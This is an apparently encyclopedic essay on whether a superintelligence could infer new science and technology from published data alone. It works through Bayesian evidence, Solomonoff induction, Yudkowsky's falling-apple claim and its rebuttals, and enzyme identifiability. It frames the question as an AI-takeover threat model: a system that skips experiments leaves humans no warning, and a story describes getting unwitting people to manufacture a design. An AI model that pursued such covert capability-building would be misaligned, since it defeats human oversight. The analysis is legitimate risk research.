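# How much new science a superintelligence could infer from existing data and literature

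## The question and the terms needed to discuss it

How much new science a superintelligence could infer from existing data and literature is an open question in the study of risks from advanced artificial intelligence. A superintelligence here means an AI system that reasons far better than the best humans in nearly every field. The public record is everything people have published or openly deposited, including papers, patents, datasets, images and code. Suppose a superintelligence had the whole public record but no laboratory. Could it correctly design a radically new technology, such as machines that assemble materials molecule by molecule, before anyone had tested any part of it?

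"No laboratory" restricts how a superintelligence learns, but somebody still has to make what it designs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, made this distinction in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008), in which a brilliant human civilisation concludes that it lives inside a computer belonging to slower and duller aliens. The humans read a handful of the aliens' physics papers, do their engineering in simulation, and then pay an unsuspecting alien to mix some vials that came in the post. The mixing only manufactures what they designed, since by then they have already learned what they needed to know.

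The answer matters for AI risk because experiments take time and leave traces. Cells can only grow so fast, and a research programme needs reagents, staff, money and many failed prototypes. If a dangerous technology takes years of trial and error, people have years to notice, and the system probably needs their help. The delay and the warning both disappear if the system can infer everything it needs from existing data and literature. Many cases fall between these two. For example, a system that needs ten experiments where humans would need ten thousand gives a little warning.

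### Three questions that are easy to confuse

The existing record contains information about a scientific question only if the record would look different if the answer were different. Suppose a sender encrypts a message with a random key that is as long as the message and used only once. The encrypted text fits every possible message of that length equally well, so intelligence does not help to recover the original. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives particle physics as a scientific example. Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. Amodei doubts that they would do drastically better if they were superintelligent, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

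A separate question is whether an ideal reasoner could extract the answer. An ideal reasoner is an imagined mind that considers every hypothesis and updates perfectly on evidence, with no limit on computation. Even this mind can fail when the data contain some information about the answer but too little to determine it. For example, suppose a cipher swaps each letter of the alphabet for another, and the intercepted text is the single word XQZ. This rules out "see" and "all", which repeat a letter, but not "the", "cat" or "dog". About thirty letters of ordinary English are usually enough to leave only one sensible reading.

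Some of what the ideal reasoner can infer may be beyond any physically possible computer. The rules of the board game Go fit on a page and determine the best move in every position, so an ideal reasoner would play perfectly after reading them. But Go has about 10<sup>170</sup> legal positions, and the observable universe has about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms, so no machine could check the positions one by one. A machine would need a shortcut to play perfectly, and nobody knows whether one exists.

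Anything a physical computer could extract from the record, an ideal reasoner could extract too, and anything an ideal reasoner could extract must be in the record. The reverse does not hold, so a proof that the data determine the answer is only weak evidence that a real machine could find it. We can also infer little about chemistry from a measurement missing in particle physics, because the measurements chemistry needs may already exist.

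### Evidence in bits

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change a belief. Its most convenient form uses odds. For two hypotheses A and B and a piece of evidence E,

$$\frac{P(A|E)}{P(B|E)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(E|A)}{P(E|B)}$$

The new odds of theory A against theory B are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under A divided by its probability under B. Suppose A gives a new crystal an 80 per cent chance of dissolving in water, B gives it 20 per cent, and the crystal dissolves. The likelihood ratio is 4, so someone who had put the odds of A against B at 1 to 8 should now put them at 1 to 2.

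A bit of evidence is an observation that doubles the odds of one hypothesis against another, so the crystal supplied two bits. Bits from independent observations add up. Ten are enough to single out one of 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, because ten yes-or-no answers that each rule out half of the remaining hypotheses leave exactly one. Real evidence seldom rules hypotheses out completely. If each observation only doubles the odds of the true hypothesis against all the others combined, ten observations raise its probability from 1 in 1,024 to about one half, and it takes ten more to reach odds of about a thousand to one.

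Yudkowsky states the theoretical limits on inference from data in *That Alien Message*. One more bit of data cannot be expected to remove more than half of the remaining probability. A repetitive message carries no more information than its compressed version. And a bit carries no information about a quantity if the two are uncorrelated across all the worlds the reasoner considers possible.

The answer to a yes-or-no question halves the number of remaining hypotheses only on average, and only if the question is well chosen. With 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, asking "is it number seven?" yields ten bits if the answer is yes, but the answer is almost always no, so the average yield is about a hundredth of a bit. Experiments are useful largely because the experimenter can pick the question that splits the rival theories most evenly, whereas a reader of the existing record is limited to the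 questions other people happened to ask.

Bayes' rule has no term for the date of an observation, so old data can support a theory as strongly as new data. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely on this in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Einstein's general relativity correctly accounted for the slow drift of Mercury's orbit, which Newton's theory got wrong. Astronomers had measured the drift long before, and scientists gave the theory less credit for it than for a new prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares regard that habit as a crutch for people prone to hindsight bias and to cheating. But the habit guards against a real danger, because anyone can fit old data by making a theory complicated enough.

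### Description length

The usual guard against that danger is to penalize theories for their complexity. The description length of a law or a dataset, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the number of bits in the shortest program that generates it. A few lines of code can print a million digits of pi, so their description length is small, while the shortest program that prints the results of a million coin tosses is almost certainly not much shorter than the list itself.

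Solomonoff induction turns this into a method of prediction. It considers every possible program, halves a program's starting weight for each extra bit of length, and keeps the programs that reproduce the data so far. No computer can carry it out in full, so it serves as a theoretical ideal. Yudkowsky treats it as the benchmark for how much anyone could extract from data. He would bet, though not at extreme odds, that no mind will ever come close to it.

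Optimism about small data rests on this weighting. A law that takes 5,000 bits to write down starts with a weight of about one in 2<sup>5,000</sup>, but 5,000 bits of evidence are enough to offset that, and a one-megabyte photograph holds eight million bits. However, not every bit in the file is evidence about the law. Most of the photograph records where the leaves happened to lie and errors from the sensor, and how much of the rest is relevant depends on the law.

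A short description can also take a lot of work to use. Alvin Djajadikerta's *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* contrasts chess, which has simple rules but an extremely complex winning strategy, with scientific theories, which can be as brief as the two postulates of special relativity. A new technology requires both a brief theory and the long work of deriving what it implies for one particular arrangement of matter.

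### Deduction, induction and abduction

Deduction draws conclusions that must be true if the premises are. An astronomer uses it to calculate the date of an eclipse from the laws of motion and the present positions of the Sun, Earth and Moon. Deduction needs no new data, and AI systems already settle long-open problems in mathematics this way. Induction extends a pattern from observed cases to unobserved ones, as when a breeder uses good records to predict the size of the next litter. Its conclusions can be wrong even when every record is accurate. Abduction proposes a new explanation, often with concepts that do not appear in the data, such as the gene.

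Djajadikerta thinks that current AI is strong at induction and weak at abduction. One of his examples is a model trained on ten million simulated solar systems, which predicted orbits accurately using a patchwork of statistical regularities but learned no representation of gravity. Another uses the records of the physician William Farr, who found that deaths in London's 1849 cholera outbreak fell with height above the Thames, and blamed bad air collecting in low places. Djajadikerta argues that an AI trained on those records could have predicted which districts would suffer next, but could never have arrived at the idea of a waterborne microorganism, because nobody had recorded such a variable.

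That example combines two failures, a missing measurement and a missing idea. The idea was possible at the time, because John Snow, another London physician, argued in the same year that people caught cholera by swallowing contaminated water. He had not seen a microbe. To support his claim, he had to gather facts that were not in Farr's tables, chiefly where the victims got their water.

An ideal reasoner doesn't need abduction as a separate step, because it starts with a list of every hypothesis. That list is far too long for any real mind to write out, and finding the right candidate may take most of the effort. Yudkowsky replies that good candidates often come from pure thought, and points out that Riemann invented his geometries before Einstein had a use for them.

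### Who holds what

Yudkowsky argues that a sufficiently intelligent system needs very little data. In 2008 he wrote that a Bayesian superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. The 2025 supplement is more measured. In it, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that experiments will constrain an AI, but they argue that the constraint is much weaker than people suppose because thinking can substitute for testing. They say old observations sometimes already contain the answer. When the observations don't, a clever reasoner can devise a quicker test, run many poor tests at once and disentangle the results, or build a device that works if any of its ten best guesses is true. Only the use of old observations is inference from existing data. The quicker tests and the poor tests are still experiments, so they support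 the claim that an AI needs few experiments, not that it needs none, and the device works only if one of the ten guesses is true.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI models on human feedback, replied to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He disagrees with Yudkowsky about the order of events, not about how much a superintelligence could infer. Before any AI can overpower humanity with nanotechnology, he expects weaker systems to have either killed people in "more boring ways" or radically advanced human research. He also expects early systems to manage large technical projects by training on smaller tasks with quick feedback and then combining those skills in big collaborations. He thinks it quite possible that most of their scientific knowledge will come from a process of inquiry that human scientists would recognise. If so, people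 would be warned by what weaker systems do, regardless of what the strongest one could do without a laboratory.

Amodei rejects both the view that superior intelligence would transform the world in seconds or days and the view that it would add little because data and social factors set the pace. He asks what the "marginal returns to intelligence" are in each field and lists what limits them, including the speed of cells, animals and hardware, the lack of data, and chaotic systems in which small errors grow so fast that vastly more computing power extends a forecast only slightly. Over time, he expects intelligence to find ways around many of these limits. His bold forecasts for biology assume an AI that designs and directs experiments, and he says explicitly that he does not mean a tool for analysing data. One of his examples partly supports the idea that existing knowledge can contain unrecognised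 discoveries. Biologists had known of CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. The clue was available all that time, though turning it into a working tool still took laboratory work.

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, his essay on the benefits of AI, Dario Amodei expects AI to help build better AI, but thinks the effect will be smaller than people imagine because limits outside intelligence remain. A commenter in an online discussion of the essay objected that nobody can be confident there are no ways to speed up or circumvent most of these bottlenecks, though Amodei does not quite claim that there are none. His later essay on risks, *The Adolescence of Technology*, uses the same definition of powerful AI, so the two essays concern the same kind of system.

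The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI is best understood as "normal technology", a general-purpose technology like electricity, whose effects arrive as people deploy it. Their follow-up that September, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, adds that many limits on AI's power are external, so a system cannot overcome them by improving its own design. In slides titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan sorts the limits on human ability into computational ones, as in chess, intrinsic ones, as in writing, and limits of knowledge, as in medical research. His thesis is that most tasks are unlike chess. Faster thinking alone should not be expected to overcome limits of knowledge.

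Much of this concerns how quickly products spread through an economy, not what a system could work out in private. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, pressed this point in a published conversation, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025). She said that full adoption depends on the most cautious hospital or law firm, but the first explosive consequence does not, especially if it comes from a harmful use that no regulator has approved. Narayanan replied that he expects gradual change. He said it would be evidence against a speed limit set by real-world learning if skills learned in games carried over to open-ended tasks, or if someone built truly convincing simulations of the real world.

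## Thought experiments about an ideal reasoner

Yudkowsky published the story *That Alien Message* on 22 May 2008 to argue that people badly underestimate how much a mind could learn from a little data. The humans in it have an average IQ of 140 on our scale. They receive only one bit of data per second, when a star somewhere in the sky becomes 256 times brighter or dimmer.

The readers look for structure before they know what the message is about. The bits fall into groups of 32, and each group resembles the one before it. After about five hours, at bit 16,385, the sequence almost starts to repeat. A picture sent row by row would do the same if each group were a cell and each row had 512 cells. But cells side by side resemble each other more than cells one above the other, which is odd for an ordinary flat picture. The flickering stops after a month and a half, when 4,194,304 bits, about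 half a megabyte, have arrived.

After years of analysis, two theories survive. Some physicists think the grid is a flattened image of objects in a five-dimensional space, with three dimensions of one kind and two of another. Others think it encodes a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change step by step according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. To avoid fooling themselves, they sometimes show gifted students only the first 32 rows, ask for a theory, and check it against the remaining 224. Ten years later a second grid arrives. Its first 128 bits are enough to rule out the automaton theory, because they fit small movements of the five-dimensional objects. A third grid shows how the movements change, and the physicists have to make major revisions to the equations they had guessed. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected.

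Yudkowsky then turns to our own world, where a superintelligence with a webcam watches an apple fall. His wording is more careful than many retellings. He says that by the third frame general relativity would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration", perhaps ranked below Newtonian mechanics, and that the machine might guess the theory from a single frame if it saw a bent blade of grass. A summary from the forum's wiki, reprinted in *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message*, makes the weaker claim that a huge team could get something like Galileo's law, that falling bodies accelerate at a constant rate, from one or two frames. But two frames are too few if the evidence is the fall itself, since two positions give a speed but no change of speed.

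Even in the story, the humans use more than the pictures to develop technology. They infer a theory of motion from the pictures, but they do their engineering only after reading the aliens' physics papers, from which they learn far more than the aliens had.

### Thinking of a theory and having reason to believe it

Two companion posts explain why Yudkowsky thinks a reasoner could infer so much from so little data. *Einstein's Arrogance* (2007) begins with a journalist asking Einstein what he would do if the eclipse observations of 1919 contradicted general relativity, his theory that gravity is the curvature of space and time. Einstein answered that he would feel sorry for God, because the theory was correct. Yudkowsky defends the answer with arithmetic. Singling out one theory among 100 million equally likely ones takes about 27 bits of evidence, because 2<sup>27</sup> is about 134 million.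 A wrong theory passes a 20-bit test about one time in a million, so about a hundred wrong theories would pass. He concludes that anyone who hits on the right equations must already have had roughly enough evidence to pick them out, since it would be a strange coincidence to have just enough evidence to think of the theory but too little to trust it.

The economist Robin Hanson objected in the comments that most theorists believe in their theories and are wrong, so Einstein may just have been lucky. Luck could account for part of his success. If a thousand physicists each back a different guess, the chance that one of them is right is a thousand times higher than for a single guesser, which is worth about ten bits and leaves 17 still to find. In *Einstein's Speed*, which he posted the day before the story, Yudkowsky grants that people remember whoever found the right theory first on the least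 evidence. But he thinks the space of theories is too large for pure chance to explain Einstein's success, and Einstein succeeded several times in a row.

Yudkowsky's arithmetic treats considering the right theory and identifying it as a single step, but these are separate steps for a machine that considers millions of theories at once. Such a machine can have the right theory on its list without any evidence, simply because the list is long. It still needs the 27 bits of evidence to know which theory to build on.

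In *Einstein's Speed*, Yudkowsky also argues that Einstein got his bits from the other known laws of physics, not by working backwards from the motions of planets. Einstein worked out what those laws had in common and asked what a law of gravity in the same style would be. For example, nobody in a closed room can tell how fast the room is moving, and Einstein thought that the same should hold, in a suitable sense, for acceleration. Yudkowsky still calls this method data-driven, because the other laws are data. He also warns readers never to forget the famous cases in which armchair reasoning failed. How Einstein actually reached his theory is a question for historians, and Smolin (2015), in *Lessons from Einstein's 1915 discovery of general relativity*, credits physical insight rather than the pursuit of beautiful mathematics.

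I find it hard to see how Einstein's success supports the claim about the webcam. He had Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism, which summarized decades of laboratory work with magnets, currents and light, while the machine in the thought experiment has only a picture of an apple. His success is much better evidence for what a reader of the whole scientific literature could do.

### What three frames of an apple can show

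A computational physicist who writes as titotal answered Yudkowsky in April 2023 with *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* In the post, titotal takes the webcam passage to mean that three frames would put Newtonian gravity near the top of a list of likely laws, and that one frame of an apple and one of grass would give general relativity a decent probability. The relativity claim is stronger than what Yudkowsky wrote. titotal defends the reading by noting that a monkey at a typewriter could also produce Newton's equations, so what matters is whether the frames give the machine knowledge it can use.

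The analysis starts by granting a good deal. Suppose the machine can decode the image file. One frame already rules out an enormous number of possible worlds. If the apple has turned slightly by the second frame, points near its middle have shifted more than points near its edge, and some markings have vanished on one side while new ones have appeared on the other. A solid object turning in three dimensions explains all of this. A third frame can show that the apple is speeding up. After that the returns shrink quickly, because twenty frames of steady acceleration already predict the twenty-first. (Three frames cannot even test whether the acceleration is steady. Any three positions fit some constant acceleration, so the first real test is the fourth frame.)

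Under Newton's law, every mass attracts every other, with a force that grows with both masses and weakens with the square of the distance. Between two apples, this attraction is too weak to see in a video of them falling side by side, so the video looks like evidence against such a force. For two 100-gram apples half a metre apart, the attraction is about 2.7 × 10<sup>-12</sup> newtons. If they floated in empty space, each would move a little over a nanometre in ten seconds, and they would take about 1.2 days to meet. titotal gives a tenth of a nanometre and five days, from an acceleration that is ten times too small, but the error doesn't affect the argument. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between metal balls in the 1790s, but he needed a ball of about 160 kilograms, a delicate torsion balance and an enclosure to keep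 out draughts.

Simpler theories also fit the frames. The camera might be aboard an accelerating spaceship, the ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or objects might speed up unless something stops them. Newton's theory needs an unseen body some 10<sup>25</sup> times heavier than anything in view, with its centre millions of times further away.

Some commenters thought this less of a stretch, since a machine that had thought of attraction between masses would soon think of planets. They also said an inverse-square law is a natural guess in three dimensions, because an influence that spreads evenly from a point is spread over a sphere whose area grows with the square of the distance. Both points make Newton's law easier to propose, but neither shows that the video contains evidence for it. Over a one-metre drop, gravity strengthens by about 3 parts in 10 million under an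 inverse-square law and about 5 parts in 10 million under an inverse-cube law, and a webcam cannot detect either change.

The grass does not help much. It bends under its own weight, which hints at a downward pull, but the amount of bending depends on its mass, stiffness and cell structure, none of which the machine knows. titotal then reveals that both pictures in the post are computer graphics, made by programs that contain neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's, so the same pixels can come from a world without either law. The pictures therefore cannot prove either law, but they could still make it somewhat more probable, because the artists were copying a world that has gravity.

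### The size of the relativistic correction

The frames would have to contain some trace of the difference between the two theories in order to favour Einstein's over Newton's. We can calculate how big that trace is. At 30 frames a second, the distance the apple falls grows from one interval to the next by

$$g(\Delta t)^2 = 9.8 \times \left(\frac{1}{30}\right)^2 \approx 0.011 \text{ metres}$$

or about 1.1 centimetres. Near the surface of a planet of mass M and radius r, general relativity changes Newton's answer by a fraction of order

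$$\frac{GM}{rc^2} = \frac{(6.67 \times 10^{-11})(5.97 \times 10^{24})}{(6.37 \times 10^{6})(3.00 \times 10^{8})^2} \approx 7 \times 10^{-10}$$

where G is the gravitational constant and c the speed of light. Seven ten-billionths of 1.1 centimetres is about 0.008 nanometres, a fraction of the width of an atom. If a webcam with 1,080 rows of pixels shows a scene one metre high, each pixel covers about 0.9 millimetres, so the correction is roughly a hundred million times smaller than a pixel.

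A better camera would not solve the problem, because the machine has to estimate the strength of gravity from the same frames, and a slightly stronger Newtonian pull would produce the same motion. Moving the camera about two millimetres downhill changes gravity by as much as the correction to Newton's theory does. To recognise the correction, the machine would need an independent and extremely precise figure for the gravity Newton's theory predicts at that spot, which requires knowing the mass and size of the Earth.

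Suppose it somehow had that figure, and the camera could measure the 1.1-centimetre change to within a tenth of a millimetre. One clip would then provide, on average, about 4 × 10<sup>-15</sup> bits of evidence for the true theory. Collecting one bit would take more than 200 trillion clips, all free of systematic error.

The accelerating spaceship complicates the argument for both sides. According to general relativity, gravity in a small enough room is indistinguishable from acceleration, so a machine that seriously considers the spaceship has found one of Einstein's starting points. But the curvature of space and time appears only as differences in gravity from place to place, and in this video those differences are the few parts in 10 million that the webcam cannot detect.

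### Short laws and large pictures

Most of the replies in Yudkowsky's defence leave these measurements alone and argue from simplicity. One reply under titotal's post points out that both theories predict almost exactly the same inverse-square force between everyday objects. Observing that force therefore gives no reason to prefer Newton, and the choice falls back on which theory was simpler to begin with. Einstein's field equations fit on one line:

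$$R_{\mu\nu} - \tfrac{1}{2}Rg_{\mu\nu} + \Lambda g_{\mu\nu} = \kappa T_{\mu\nu}$$

The left side describes the curvature of space and time, and the right side describes the matter and energy present. The equation is short partly because each R stands for a long expression. But a machine that had spent the equivalent of many lifetimes studying curved geometry might find those expressions as natural as we find straight lines.

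titotal answered that Newton's theory takes far fewer symbols, and that anyone programming a falling apple would use neither theory and simply write in a constant downward force. The defender replied that this confuses a law that is quick to compute with one that is short to state, and Solomonoff induction penalizes only length. That is a fair correction, but the constant force is also the shortest to state. It beats both theories on the apple alone. General relativity becomes attractive once there are other things to explain, such as the fact that nothing travels faster than light, which Newton's instantaneous gravity violates.

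Another commenter argued that an ideal reasoner should have data to spare, because the basic laws of physics might fit in less than a kilobyte of code, while a few images can hold megabytes. Three uncompressed high-definition frames do contain about 150 million bits, but almost none of them concern gravity. Measuring a change of 1.1 centimetres to within a tenth of a millimetre distinguishes about a hundred values, which is roughly seven bits. Those bits give the apple's acceleration, which every theory of gravity has to take from observation anyway.

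Several commenters suggested starting from light rather than from the apple's fall. Lenses bend red and blue by different amounts and leave coloured fringes around the apple, and water drops on its skin refract what lies behind them. A sufficiently clever machine might get from there to the laws of electromagnetism, then to special relativity, and then ask how gravity could fit. This seems a better route, since it resembles the one Einstein took. But an ordinary camera reduces the spectrum to three numbers per pixel, and the machine does not know which wavelengths they represent. titotal adds that the spectrum of a hot object depends on its temperature, which the machine has no concept of. The dark lines in the spectrum of sunlight would be far more informative, but a webcam isn't built to separate them from noise.

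Another reply is that apples could not exist in a purely Newtonian world, because solid matter and chemistry depend on quantum mechanics. A machine could therefore simulate many possible universes and keep those that produce apples. This argument has some merit for an ideal reasoner, but the simulations would be far beyond any physical machine. It also assumes that the machine knows the red patch is a real fruit made of atoms, even though the computer-generated apple looks the same.

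### The cost of getting from laws to pixels

The laws of physics do not mention webcams. A program that reproduces the video must contain the laws and also a way of getting from them to the pixels. It has to specify a planet, an apple, a light source, a lens, a sensor and a file format, and say where in the universe the camera is. Philosophers and AI researchers call the connecting part a bridge rule or bridge hypothesis. The total cost of an explanation, in bits, is then

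$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{laws}} + L_{\text{bridge}} + L_{\text{remaining detail}}$$

Solomonoff induction weighs only the combined length of the physical law and the bridge rule, so it will favor a worse law if that shortens the bridge rule by more bits than it lengthens the law. One commenter on titotal's post expected an ideal reasoner watching the apple to do this, putting most of its belief in laws more complicated than Newton's with simpler links to the camera.

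A short video can also be described by a very short program, such as a ray tracer, which draws three-dimensional scenes by following rays of light and can fit in a few dozen lines of code. Adding a red ball and an instruction to move it a bit further down each frame captures most of the regularity in the three frames without any law of gravity. A defender of the short-laws argument guessed that the bridge rules might take about a megabyte. If so, the physical explanation must shorten the description of the three frames by at least that much to be shorter overall than the ray tracer, and much of what the ray tracer leaves unexplained is sensor noise, which no law compresses. Nobody has worked out these lengths, so the figures are only a guide to what the argument depends on.

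The objection has limits. General relativity and Newtonian gravity need nearly the same bridge rules, so the complexity those rules add cancels out when a reasoner compares the two theories. That added complexity is also fixed, while the compression a theory provides grows with every hour of varied video. A theorem shows that an ideal reasoner's predictions converge on the truth given enough data from any computable source. But three frames are far too little data for the compression to outweigh the complexity of the bridge rules.

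It is easy to overlook how much information researchers supply to a program that appears to make a discovery. *Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data* (SforSingularity, 2009) presented a program by the Cornell researchers Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson as a partial proof of concept for Yudkowsky's claim about a superintelligence. The program had found conserved quantities, such as energy, in recordings of simple moving systems. A commenter, SilasBarta, replied that the researchers had supplied "89 of the 90 bits". They had reduced the scene to a few positions and velocities, picked heavy objects so that air resistance hardly mattered, and told the program to look for quantities that stay constant. Yudkowsky called the result "5% intelligence and 95% rigged demo" and agreed that it did not support his claim.

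### From three frames to the scientific record

Taken literally, Yudkowsky's claim about the apple is very hard to refute. An ideal reasoner has general relativity among its hypotheses before it sees any frames. A physical superintelligence has to choose which theories to spend time on, but one that favored simple geometrical laws might well think of general relativity early. The frames support the theory slightly, by suggesting a three-dimensional space in which objects move smoothly, but they support Newton's theory and countless others just as much. The calculation does rule out the stronger claim that the three frames could give the machine a reason to prefer general relativity, or to rely on it in a design.

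A thought experiment like *That Alien Message* can expose a mistake people sometimes make, which is to assume that because there is a limit to what anyone can learn from data, human scientists must be near it. The story makes it easy to imagine a mind far beyond ours that breaks no law of probability. But it can't show how much information a real dataset contains, because Yudkowsky invented the aliens' universe and gave it laws that show up clearly in a few half-megabyte pictures. For our universe, someone has to calculate the amount, as with the apple, and the answer will vary from one question to the next.

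There is also little in the story about how much computation the search would take. Schmidhuber's *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) notes that no general method exists for finding the shortest program behind a set of data, which is why physicists have traditionally explained the world one small piece at a time. Marcus Hutter, who developed a mathematical theory of ideal reasoning agents, said in a Lex Fridman Podcast interview (*Marcus Hutter*) that even the laws physicists have already found are very hard to compute, though they are simple and elegant.

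The whole scientific record is larger than three webcam frames and contains kinds of observations they lack. Astronomers have measured the extra drift in Mercury's orbit, about 43 arcseconds a century, and the bending of starlight near the edge of the Sun, about 1.75 arcseconds. Both effects are far too small to notice by chance, so people built instruments and planned observations to detect them. The record also provides much of the information needed for the bridge rules, because papers usually describe the instrument, what it measured and the units. titotal accepts that no real AI would be as restricted as the one with the webcam, but insists that some conclusions will still need observations nobody has made.

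*Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* (2023), another reply to Yudkowsky, gives the example of the author's three siblings, of whom the first is male and the second female. No intelligence could work out the third sibling's sex from that information alone, but the author's Facebook page might settle it at once. Similarly, a superintelligence with access to the public record might find answers there that it could not infer from less information.

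## Mathematical limits on what finite data can determine

The theorem that an ideal reasoner's predictions converge on the truth also limits how many errors the reasoner can make on the way. Ray Solomonoff, who invented Solomonoff induction in the 1960s, proved the limit, and it is the best mathematical news there is for anyone who thinks a little data goes a long way. Suppose a program k bits long generates a sequence of zeros and ones, perhaps partly at random. Before each new bit, P is the probability of a 0 according to that program, and M is the probability according to Solomonoff induction. In the form given by Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, the limit is

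$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}(P_n - M_n)^2 \le \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,k + O(1)$$

The sum runs over the whole sequence, and E is the average over the sequences the program might produce. O(1) is a constant that does not depend on the program. For a 500-bit law, about 60 characters of text, the total is about 173 plus that constant. A prediction that is off by 0.5 adds 0.25 to the total, so the reasoner will make only about 700 errors of that size on average, even if the data never end.

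The reason is easiest to see for a law without randomness. Suppose the reasoner always predicts whatever the programs with most of the remaining weight predict. Each wrong prediction then eliminates at least half of that weight. The true program starts with a weight of one in 2<sup>500</sup> and never loses it, so after 500 mistakes no other program can remain. The number of wrong theories doesn't matter, because their combined weight was less than one to begin with.

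### What the bound leaves out

Solomonoff induction is uncomputable because it requires knowing which programs eventually produce an output and which run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine this. A real machine has to search a limited set of programs, and it loses Solomonoff induction's guarantee if the true program is not in that set.

The length k also has to cover everything in the data, not only the part that interests a scientist. Bauwens and Kuznetsov give the example of learning to tell black-and-white films from colour ones. The rule is simple, but a program that generates realistic films would be enormous, so Solomonoff's bound is very weak. They looked for better bounds on the errors that matter. If a short rule can classify each item within a fixed time limit, the total squared error grows at most roughly as the cube of the rule's length.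 For patterns in general, the best bound they could prove grows exponentially with the pattern's length, and for a 500-bit pattern it contains the factor 2<sup>1000</sup>. They do not know whether a much smaller bound holds. The figure of 173 therefore doesn't apply to a 500-bit law of physics hidden in a video full of leaves and sensor noise.

A more serious gap for an engineer is that the bound limits the total error but not when the errors happen. A reasoner could predict a million old observations perfectly and then be completely wrong about the first machine of a new kind. That failure would add at most 1 to the total error, and the bound allows up to 173.

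And if two theories assign the same probabilities to everything in the stream, the likelihood ratio between them is always 1, so their odds stay wherever the starting weights put them. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, are not troubled by this, because they hold that good decisions require good predictions and not a true model. That is reasonable for someone who only needs to know how the same stream continues. But a designer usually wants to know what will happen under conditions that the stream never included, and there the tied theories can disagree. (They can also disagree about what causes what, which raises problems of its own.)

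### Numbers the data cannot fix

Even when scientists know the right equation, the data may not determine the numbers in it. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions in cells, are a good example. The usual equation for the rate v of such a reaction is

$$v = \frac{V_{\max}\,S}{K_m + S}$$

where S is the concentration of the substance the enzyme acts on, V<sub>max</sub> is the highest rate the enzyme can reach, and K<sub>m</sub> is the concentration at which it reaches half that rate. Suppose every published measurement was made at S = 1. If V<sub>max</sub> is 10 and K<sub>m</sub> is 100, the rate is 10/101, or 0.0990. If they are 20 and 201, the rate is 20/202, which is exactly the same number. Infinitely many other pairs also give it. The two parameters are structurally unidentifiable from these data, which means that even unlimited perfect measurements of this kind could not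 fix them.

At S = 1, the pairs (10, 100) and (20, 200) give rates of 0.0990 and 0.0995, so a perfect instrument could tell them apart. But if each reading has a random error of 5 per cent, it takes about 400 readings for the difference to reach twice the uncertainty in their average. If the stock solution is also 1 per cent stronger than labelled, all the readings shift together, and repeating them won't correct the error. This is a failure of practical identifiability. At S = 1,000, the same two pairs give rates of 9.1 and 16.7, which a single rough measurement can tell apart.

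The readings at low concentration are nearly redundant because the rate there is close to S multiplied by V<sub>max</sub>/K<sub>m</sub>, and that ratio is 0.1 for both pairs. The ratio is enough to predict the rate at low concentrations, but not to design a reactor that runs at S = 1,000. The pair (1,000, 10,000) also fits the old readings to within about 1 per cent, and it predicts a rate of 91 at that concentration.

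A superintelligence could look beyond one table of readings for measurements on related enzymes, or try to calculate the rate from the protein's structure. Parameters are unidentifiable only relative to a particular kind of data, so a proof that one dataset cannot determine them leaves open whether the whole public record can.

### Sloppy models and the choice of experiments

Models of living cells contain dozens of equations like the one for the enzyme. Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues, in *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (2007), examined 17 of these models, which had from about ten to more than 200 parameters each. They calculated how much each model's behaviour changed when its parameters moved away from their published values. A few combinations of parameters changed the behaviour a great deal, and others had little effect. In all but one of the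 models, the sensitivities (the eigenvalues of a matrix of second derivatives) spanned more than a factor of a million. In those models, the least important combination had to change over a thousand times as much as the most important one to have the same effect on behaviour. Gutenkunst and colleagues call such models sloppy.

Sloppiness makes it very hard to recover individual parameters. Gutenkunst and colleagues considered an ideal case in which each model was exactly right and there were 100 times as many data points as parameters, with a 10 per cent error in each data point. In most of the models, many parameters were still uncertain by more than 100 per cent.

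But the same property makes prediction easier. Kevin Brown and colleagues had earlier modeled how rat cells respond to growth factors, fitting the model's 48 parameters to 68 data points from 14 experiments. The fit left every parameter uncertain by more than a factor of 50. The model still made precise predictions about how the cells would respond to interventions, and experiments confirmed some of them. The predictions were precise because the data had fixed the few combinations of parameters that mattered. Measuring the parameters one at a time would have worked less well, since a single imprecise value would often have ruined the predictions. A reader of the existing literature might therefore predict a good deal about a cell without knowing most of the model's parameters.

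Apgar and colleagues replied in 2010 that well-chosen experiments could fix the parameters too. Using Brown's model, they considered about 164,000 possible experiments that varied the doses of growth factor and removed or boosted particular proteins. Five of these together would fix all 48 parameters to within 10 per cent, according to *The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems* (White, Tolman and colleagues, 2016). Each of the five covered parameter combinations that the others missed. Apgar's group only simulated the experiments. *Convergence in parameters and predictions using computational experimental design* (Hagen, White and Tidor, 2013) also used simulated data, and found that a handful of selected experiments could constrain a growth-factor model.

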